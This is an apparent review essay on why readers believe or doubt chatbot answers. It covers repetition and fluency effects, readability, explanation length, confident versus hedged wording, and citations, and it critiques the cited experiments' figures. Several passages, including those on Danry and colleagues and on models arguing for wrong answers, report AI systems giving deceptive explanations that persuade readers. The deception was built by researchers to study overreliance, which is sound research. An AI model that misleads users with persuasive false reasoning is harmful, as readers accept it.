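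Most of the evidence for the theory comes from repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge a second list, which mixes some of those statements with new ones, and they rate the repeated ones as truer. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the early experiments and measured the effect in two ways. Ratings of a statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and repeated statements were rated 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones.

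*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) has since drawn on much more evidence. It combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect size of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). By the same conversion as before, that would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 64%. The estimate is corrected for small studies that report suspiciously large effects. Some correction was clearly necessary, because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the truth effect reported a significant result, which hardly ever happens unless non-significant results go unpublished.

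The effect appears in many settings. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists experiments with consumer testimonials, opinions and false news stories, with delays from minutes to months between readings. Hassan and Barber repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that they seemed truer the more often people had seen them. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite work in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people already knew.

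Repetition also raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, 0.46 and 0.33 in the studies that Ye and colleagues collected. The difference was not significant after adjusting for study design. In signal detection terms, repetition mostly lowers the reader's threshold for accepting a claim and has little effect on her ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Whether repetition can stand in for good prose

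Readers usually see a chatbot's answer only once, so the truth effect applies to them only if repetition increases belief by making statements easier to process, and if other kinds of ease have the same effect. Both assumptions are open to dispute. Under the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues treat as an alternative to fluency that could also operate alongside it, the first reading links related ideas in memory, and these links make the statement seem truer the second time. Those links would not yet have formed when someone reads a smooth answer for the first time.

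Experiments that train people to distrust ease give another reason for doubt. Christian Unkelbach had people judge statements whose truth was easy to determine, and told them after each one whether they were correct. He always showed the false statements in high-contrast colours and the true ones in faint colours. When the same people moved on to difficult statements, they judged the faint ones to be truer. The training also carried over to repetition, making new statements seem truer than repeated ones.

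Silva and colleagues adapted this training and found that people unlearned the link between repetition and truth less readily than the link between legibility and truth. When they varied colour and repetition independently in the same test, the distrust people had learned from colour no longer spread to repetition. Readers can apparently tell some sources of ease apart, so a result about repeated trivia may not hold for clear type, and is even less certain to hold for well-written paragraphs.

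The legibility effect has not held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but judged them no truer. They also tested whether ease of reading affects belief when it is unexpected, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. An earlier experiment had found an effect of 0.51 for such a switch, but Aktepe and Heck found none. After pooling their data with the published studies, they concluded that colour contrast may affect belief less reliably than psychologists had thought. Estimates from earlier experiments had ranged from about 0.12 to 1.65.

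Since people did read the clear statements faster, either the faster reading did not produce a feeling of ease or that feeling did not affect belief. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people judged rhyming statements truer than versions that did not rhyme. Rhyme is closer to prose style than colour is, but chatbots seldom rhyme unless asked.

### When ease stops working

The size of the truth effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. The effect was 0.47 when they simply read the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. It was only 0.10 when they judged whether each statement was true. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on the feeling of ease. This protection seems to fade after about two days. Someone who reads a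 chatbot's answer to decide whether to believe it resembles the people who judged truth, while someone who skims it for the recommendation resembles those who simply read.

General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition, but more specific information did. People who had learned that a particular source was unreliable rated repeated statements as less true than new ones (−0.73). Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" also reversed the effect (−0.57). These estimates rest on 16 and 7 effect sizes respectively, and the studies also differed in other ways.

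The effect is smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia (0.41), perhaps because people are warier of headlines or because researchers choose trivia for its ambiguity. Psychologists disagree about whether the effect extends to wildly implausible claims. Bowes and Fazio cite experiments in which repetition made even those claims more believable, while Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably do so.

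In nearly all these experiments, each person judged a mixture of repeated and new statements, so some felt easier to read than others. A few experiments instead compared one group that saw only repeated statements with another that saw only new ones. Their average effect was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too imprecise to show whether repetition affects belief without that contrast. If ease affects belief only by comparison, a fluent answer should gain most when it appears beside a clumsy one, and someone who reads only chatbot prose may not find it more believable for being fluent.

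### Text that feels easier than it measures

Readability formulas are the usual way to measure how easy a text is. One of the best known is

Flesch reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

so high scores go to short sentences and short words. "The enzyme needs a day to recover" scores about 79, which counts as fairly easy. "Recover day the to a needs enzyme" scores exactly the same, because word order does not enter the formula. Nor does it matter to the score whether each sentence follows from the one before.

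Readability scores can be a poor guide to how easy readers find a text. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better*, the closest test of fluency theory on machine text, reports four experiments that compared messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. The human messages were objectively easier to read, but readers in the first two experiments found GPT-4o's messages easier, rated them as truer and liked them more. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's messages in the third experiment, which matched the two sets for objective reading ease, and in the fourth, which also matched their arguments.

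Neither shorter words nor a better choice of arguments can explain this preference. How easy the messages felt to read is a reasonable candidate, but the experiments varied who wrote the messages and had readers rate the ease. Someone who likes a message may rate it as easy, true and likeable, in which case the ease did not produce the belief. A stronger test would make some of GPT-4o's own messages harder to follow, for instance by moving sentences out of their natural order, and see whether people then found the same claims less true. The human messages also came from lay writers, and a professional might have matched GPT-4o.

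The preprint offers an explanation based on predictive coding, the idea that readers constantly guess how a text will continue. A language model writes by producing likely continuations, so its sentences may match those guesses more often than a person's do. Psycholinguists express how unexpected a word is as its surprisal:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> P(word | preceding words).

A word that has a 1 in 2 chance of coming next, given the words before it, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a 1 in 8 chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. Readers generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal.

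Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, looked for this difference in 496 news articles that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had rewritten after being told to keep all the facts. Surprisal fell by 6.5% on average, as the explanation requires, but the rewrites also used longer and rarer words and repeated themselves less. Cekini and colleagues had trained a program on eye-movement records to predict how long a reader would spend on each word. It predicted 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. Because the rewrites were about 3% shorter, the predicted time for a whole article was slightly lower, at 115.6 seconds instead of 117.1.

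Predictable text is therefore not necessarily quick to read. Readers' sense of ease may depend more on whether a sentence goes where they expect than on how long its words are. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, these results would fit with those for GPT-4o's messages, which felt easy despite their worse scores. The reading times are also predictions, from a program whose typical error for a whole passage is 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, several times the difference it found. The program learned only from human writing, so it may consistently misjudge machine prose, and averaging over hundreds of articles cancels only random errors. The surprisal figures came from a small language model, so part of the drop may arise because one language model's text is easy for another to predict.

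Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, found the same mismatch in explanations of false health claims about COVID-19. Professional fact-checkers wrote one set of articles, and GPT-4 and two other models wrote the other. The models' articles scored as harder to read, expressed less certainty and presented less evidence. Zhou and colleagues then showed each of 99 people five pairs of articles, without telling them that a machine had written any. People preferred the model's article for clarity in about 62% of the 495 comparisons, and for completeness and persuasiveness in almost the same share. They praised the models' articles for their focus, neutral tone and professional look.

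The readability scores came from the whole collection, in which the human articles averaged 765 words. The pairs used only human articles of 250 to 350 words, which may have been easier or harder to read than the rest. The similarity of the three shares also suggests that people formed one overall preference and reported it three times. Still, complexity does not seem to have put the models at much of a disadvantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), messages from language models were longer and had more complex syntax than those from people with an incentive to persuade, but were more persuasive.

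### Simpler summaries and better understanding

Readers may believe a clear text more because they have understood it, which is a good reason. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) tested both trust and understanding with summaries of research from *PNAS*, a general science journal. Scientists who publish there write a short "significance statement" for readers outside their field. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers and the journal's instructions, and GPT-4 wrote simpler statements than the scientists had. Everyday words made up 75.5% of GPT-4's text and 69.8% of the scientists' text.

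In the first experiment, 274 people each read three statements, drawn from the five pairs that differed most in everyday vocabulary. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated GPT-4's versions about 1.5 points clearer, and the scientist behind them as more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). A second experiment with 250 other people used twenty pairs. They again rated GPT-4's versions clearer, by 1.1 points, and the scientists as less intelligent, but the gains in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than a tenth of a point and could have been due to chance.

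Much clearer summaries were thus rated only slightly more credible, by 0.17 points for each extra point of clarity in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. The instruction to judge by how the summary was written should have strengthened the effect. The lower ratings for intelligence also fit the theory poorly, because ease of reading should make an author look competent. Perhaps readers also believe that clever people write difficult prose, as reviewers of scientific papers once seemed to.

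The second experiment tested understanding by asking people to summarise each text in their own words after it had left the screen. Their summaries were more accurate when they had read GPT-4's version (0.92 against 0.72 on the marking scale). They also did slightly better on a multiple-choice question after reading that version, but the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o marked the summaries without knowing which version a person had read, but they may have favoured summaries that echoed GPT-4's phrasing. Simpler wording may also not be the only cause, because GPT-4 worked from the abstract and may have chosen different points from the scientists.

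If simplicity does improve understanding, it could help a reader catch a mistake. The woman with the simvastatin is more likely to question the claim that grapefruit's effect wears off in a few hours if she can see that the whole answer depends on it. Markowitz's materials could not test this because every statement in them described real research.

### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

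For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers for accuracy, and 44% fell into the lower category. The researchers then recruited 300 people for three experiments, using 30 replies from HealthTap doctors, 30 of GPT-3's more accurate answers and 30 of its less accurate ones.

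In the first experiment, people could not tell whether a doctor or a machine had written a reply. They guessed correctly 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people each rated ten replies without knowing who had written them. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and the replies' Flesch scores.

| | Doctors' replies | More accurate GPT-3 answers | Less accurate GPT-3 answers |
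|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch reading ease | 24.6 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| "I understood the reply" | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Share who called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers felt that they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors', although the Flesch readability scores did not differ significantly. The Flesch formula does not account for typing and punctuation errors, which appear in some of the doctors' replies. One reply, on how to tape a footballer's fingers, has several typing errors and an unclosed bracket. In another, the doctor begins by telling the patient to see a "PCPNeurologist". GPT-3's answer on taping is tidier but contains less information.

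People may not have been wrong to prefer a machine's replies to a doctor's, since other doctors who rated both without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Comparing people's judgements of GPT-3's more and less accurate answers shows how discerning they were. They called 95% of the more accurate answers valid and 87% of the less accurate ones. By the formulas in the previous section, this gives a *d*′ of about 0.5 and a *c* of about −1.4, meaning that they had some ability to tell the two apart but accepted nearly everything.

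"Less accurate" answers were not always wrong. An answer got that label if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of the answers that people accepted may have been vague or incomplete. When asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and named the usual treatment, while GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Readers might have done better with answers that were actually false. They also only imagined being the patient, and someone with the symptoms might know more about them or read more carefully.

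GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer mistakes. Readers therefore meet bad answers less often, but they may not recognise them any better. A *d*′ of 0.5 could overstate how well readers detect the remaining errors if these appear in longer and better-argued answers than GPT-3's, which averaged little more than 40 words.

People may get better at judging a model's answers as they see more of them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, participants became less likely over successive questions to follow a model that argued for wrong answers, but they stayed as likely to follow a truthful one. The paper suggests that people became attuned to the model's persuasive style. But if they had simply come to dislike the style, they should also have followed the truthful model less, unless the two models wrote differently. They were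 probably noticing something wrong in what the deceptive model told them.

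## How explanations, length and expressed confidence affect reliance

A chatbot that answers a question about grapefruit and simvastatin will usually give reasons, write several sentences and sound confident. These features tend to occur together, because explanations make an answer longer and reasons in its favour make it sound more certain. If the reader follows the advice, any of the three could be responsible, and experiments have only partly separated their effects.

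### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and these probabilities are a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information readers can recover from the model's explanation of its answer. For multiple-choice exam questions, they recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own short answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability of "true". They had 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

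The table shows how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates matched the truth. Lower calibration error and higher AUC are better. The rows for matched wording come from a later analysis, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
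| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers were too confident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, but readers were no better at spotting that model's mistakes. The gap was smaller because more of the model's answers were right, so readers' high confidence was more often justified, and because the model was somewhat underconfident.

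The difference in AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap, was wide for all three models. Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers were more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, while the models assigned it the higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. With GPT-3.5, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did not clearly do better than the rest.

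Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why the explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already given an answer may tend to produce text that fits it. The experiment's prompt encouraged this by giving the model its answer and asking it to explain the choice. A model that works through a problem before answering might express more doubt.

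### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, 179 other people read answers with long explanations, short explanations and no explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The texts without an explanation, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

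Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and treating length as a sign of accuracy.

The longer explanations also contained more reasons, which could have swayed readers rather than the length itself. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer-review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information as shorter ones. Length alone can therefore impress readers, but nobody has shown how much of the effect of longer chatbot explanations is due to length.

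### Confident and hedged wording

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so the wording carried no information about whether the answer was right. Readers' confidence still rose clearly with each step up in expressed certainty.

This was only partly a response to tone. For the unsure version, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the model to explain why it was not sure, so the text often contained reasons for doubt. One such explanation, for a correct answer to a physics question, ended by recommending a different option. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment with 81 people, in which the model rewrote its ordinary explanation to sound more or less sure. In the example they print, the unsure version keeps the original reasoning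 and adds phrases such as "I am not entirely sure".

They then asked what would happen if a model's wording matched its probabilities. To estimate this, they reanalysed the judgements they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording happened to fit, but did not show readers a system that worked this way. For GPT-3.5, a fit meant "not sure" when the model's probability was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the table shows, both gaps narrowed for all three models, and readers of GPT-4o mini's answers ended up better calibrated than the model. The further experiment gave similar results for the two models it covered.

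Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same data, which makes the method look better than it otherwise would. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589 with ordinary explanations. A live system might do better if readers learned that the wording was worth following, or worse if they stopped noticing it.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a pharmacist.

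In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the confidence and detail of AI responses separately. The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and could then move the slider. Low-detail responses contained one citation, one fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses had at least two of each. Both kinds came in a hedged version ("it might be"), a plain version, and an emphatic version with words such as "undoubtedly".

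Wu and colleagues measured two kinds of change in belief. A belief shift is the number of points a person moves towards the AI's position. A belief switch means crossing the midpoint, from thinking a claim is true to thinking it is false, or the reverse. Someone who moves from 70 to 60 after the AI disputes a claim has shifted by 10 points without switching.

High detail multiplied people's odds of switching by about 2.4 and increased the average shift by 3.7 points. Plain wording produced the largest average shift, at 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic wording and 10.6 for hedged wording. Plain wording also roughly doubled the odds of switching compared with hedged wording, but emphatic wording did not reliably increase them. The effect of detail did not differ significantly across the three wordings.

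Steyvers and colleagues found the most confidence in answers that began "I am sure", which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the two experiments used different middle levels. Steyvers and colleagues used a hedge, "I am somewhat sure", whereas Wu and colleagues used a plain statement of the answer, as chatbots do by default. Both experiments show that hedging weakens an answer's influence. Wu and colleagues also found that emphasis gains nothing over a plain statement and may put off readers who disagree.

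After a hedged response, 22.7% of beliefs moved away from the AI's position, compared with about 17.5% after a plain or emphatic one. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so on those claims hedging led people away from the truth. This also means the experiment cannot show whether detail or tone affects discernment. The high-detail responses were longer and included citations, facts and statistics, so people who moved further after reading them may have been responding to better evidence.

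Other research on hedging has found similar effects. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people rely less on a model's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes tests in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but often took readers more time and did not reliably help them rely on the right answers. In signal detection terms, a hedge on every answer raises the reader's threshold but does not change *d*′. Hedges can improve *d*′ only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

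Language models' expressions of doubt are currently unreliable. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which these expressions did not track the models' internal confidence. Readers who have learned to take "probably" seriously from people may therefore be misled when a chatbot uses the word, and an unhedged answer is no safer to rely on.

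### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In an early experiment, people who read ChatGPT's verdicts and explanations judged claims more accurately overall than people without help, but less accurately when ChatGPT was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues used claims that others had written to be hard to check. The 16 people who read answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for the 16 without help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. On those, its readers scored 87% and the unaided group 61%, but on the claims it got wrong, its readers scored 35% and the unaided group 49%.

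The unaided group saw neither ChatGPT's verdict nor its reasons, so the fall from 49% to 35% may have come from the wrong verdict alone. Later experiments tested the effect of explanations separately by comparing answers that included an explanation with the same answers without one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation. Some also had links to sources, but the figures below are for answers without links. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished school science but could rarely solve the problems,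 and paid them for each correct judgement of whether the AI's answer was right. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| *d*′ | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| *c* | −0.61 | −0.86 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
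| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| *d*′ | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| *c* | −0.18 | −0.42 |

The values of *d*′ and *c* are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas given earlier. The *d*′ for Kim and colleagues is negative because they deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so people were drawn to the wrong answer before they saw Theta's response.

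In both experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer. They raised acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4 to 5 points, so discernment did not suffer. It may have improved slightly, but the rises in *d*′ are small enough to be due to chance. The experiments therefore support part of the warning from Si and colleagues, because explanations did increase acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than the comparison with an unaided group suggested.

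Explanations changed readers' impressions more than their choices. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised ratings of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7, and lowered the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Outside an experiment, a follow-up question may be the reader's best chance of discovering the mistake. A test that allows only one response would not capture any mistakes readers miss because they ask fewer questions.

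### Whether readers notice bad reasoning

If readers responded only to the surface of an explanation, a bad argument would persuade them as well as an equally smooth good one. Kim and colleagues could examine this because 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

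People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Some of them evidently checked the reasoning, and one participant worked out that the true share was closer to half. But 69.7% is only slightly below the 73% who agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation, so the main effect of a contradiction seems to have been to cancel the extra agreement that an explanation brings. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may also differ from the other nine in other ways.

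*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested reasoning on a larger scale, with 1,192 people and 23,840 judgements. People rated how true a news headline or trivia statement was, from 1 to 5, then saw feedback from an AI and could revise their rating. Half of these people saw only "true" or "false", and the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true statement false or a false one true.

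Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. As in the experiments with right and wrong answers, most of the effect came from the verdict and the rest from the explanation. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who said they knew a topic well were, if anything, more easily persuaded that a false headline was true.

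Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so these features probably don't explain the difference. People's initial ratings may explain it instead. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's initial ratings were somewhat accurate, deceptive explanations could have changed them more without being more persuasive.

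Danry and colleagues also did not include the comparison in their preregistered plan. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, lists another paper whose title calls deceptive AI systems "just as convincing as honest" ones. The safer conclusion is that deceptive explanations can persuade people, and that being false does not make them noticeably less persuasive.

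Faulty logic weakened deceptive explanations when the headline was false. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. One invalid explanation supported a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by saying that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was launching a bus tour, which could be true even if the event did not exist. For false headlines, invalid explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines, which the deceptive explanations called false, invalid logic did not detectably reduce the deception.

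This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of judgements. The study used only 28 headlines, so the result for false ones depends on a handful of invalid explanations. The statistical analysis also treated repeated ratings of the same headline as independent. The material contains mistakes too. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. That example comes from the trivia set, whereas the results above concern headlines.

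Readers in both experiments also reacted to flaws in the content, so they don't respond only to surface features. When readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues correctly overruled ChatGPT, the most common reason they gave (41%) was that its explanation contradicted itself. But where the data allow a count, readers missed these flaws more often than they caught them, and all the flaws could be found without outside knowledge. The wrong answer about grapefruit has no such flaw, because spotting its one false premise takes outside knowledge.

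### When explanations expose errors

Defenders of explanations argue that they let the reader check each step of the reasoning for mistakes, which a bare "yes" does not. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that this worked well in one setting but not in another.

In the successful case, explanations helped people both to follow good advice and to reject bad advice. People answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the model's answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With the model's explanations as well, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Their overall score rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's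 own 60%.

The other setting used visual puzzles in which people worked out which pattern completed a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a separate test with the same kind of puzzle, people who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

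The contrast probably arises because explanations of LSAT questions are easier to check than explanations of visual puzzles. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage. To check a written account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate words back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. But different models wrote the explanations in the two settings, so the quality of the explanations may also have mattered, and the groups had only 20 people each. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

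Readers also need a reason to check an answer. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile. Someone who asked a chatbot to save time has little reason to check, unless the stakes are high.

An explanation can also present both sides of a claim. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed readers both texts. Compared with a one-sided explanation, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Accuracy fell on those claims because readers no longer had a verdict to follow and ChatGPT could write a convincing case for the wrong side.

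Palod and colleagues kept the verdict and added arguments for and against it. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with this two-sided explanation, compared with 58.0% with a one-sided explanation and 54.2% with none. With the two-sided explanation, they accepted 67.7% of right answers, fewer than with a one-sided explanation but more than with none. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this, because people who read the model's full working had a *d*′ (a measure of that ability) of 0.57, about the same as the 0.54 for two-sided explanations. With 100 judgements of each kind per group, each of these values has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to rank the formats.

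A two-sided explanation helps readers overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time, according to figures from Si and colleagues, or less than about 64%, according to figures from Palod and colleagues. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the Palod figures imply that a two-sided explanation would lead readers to reject about 18 additional right answers for each additional wrong one they caught. That tradeoff would be bad for trivia but could be good for advice about a medicine.

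## How citations, page design and AI labels change the judgement

Readers also respond to what surrounds an answer, such as links to sources, the layout of the page, or a notice that a machine wrote the text. Experimenters can vary any of these without changing the wording, so their effects are easier to isolate than those of explanations or length. These cues can also mislead, because a chatbot can attach a link to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

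### Relevant and irrelevant citations

Suppose the wrong answer about grapefruit ended with a link to a reputable page about the gut enzyme. The page might be accurate but not mention how long the effect lasts, which is the one point the answer gets wrong. The woman would have to open the page to find this out.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over them. Some people saw addresses found by searching the web for the text of the answer, while others saw addresses from earlier participants' questions, which made them usually irrelevant.

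Citations raised trust, but their number hardly mattered. The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* gives average trust ratings of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points. Random ones added 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. The paper reports no direct test of this gain. Judging from the spread of the ratings, the gain has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the true gain may be zero. The real uncertainty is greater, because the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

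A much larger experiment gives better evidence that bad citations raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults search results on nine public questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Some people saw it with clickable references, which were valid for some questions and invented or broken for others. References raised the text's credibility and people's willingness to share it, and bad references did so as much as good ones. The gain in credibility was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

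The two experiments' results conflict on whether citation quality matters, since Ding and colleagues found that random citations did worse than relevant ones. The results may differ because a web address taken from someone else's question looks wrong immediately, while an invented reference can look right until someone tries to open it.

Neither experiment shows that citations make people believe more falsehoods. Li and Aral kept the text the same whether its references were good or bad, so a reader who trusted it despite a broken link was not necessarily wrong about its content. Measuring discernment would require attaching citations to both true and false answers and comparing *d*′ with and without them. Citations may also help by prompting people to look further, since Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on the results when references were present.

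### Why readers who check trust less

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and 42% of participants did so at least once. This was checking only in a loose sense, because hovering showed the page's address but not its contents.

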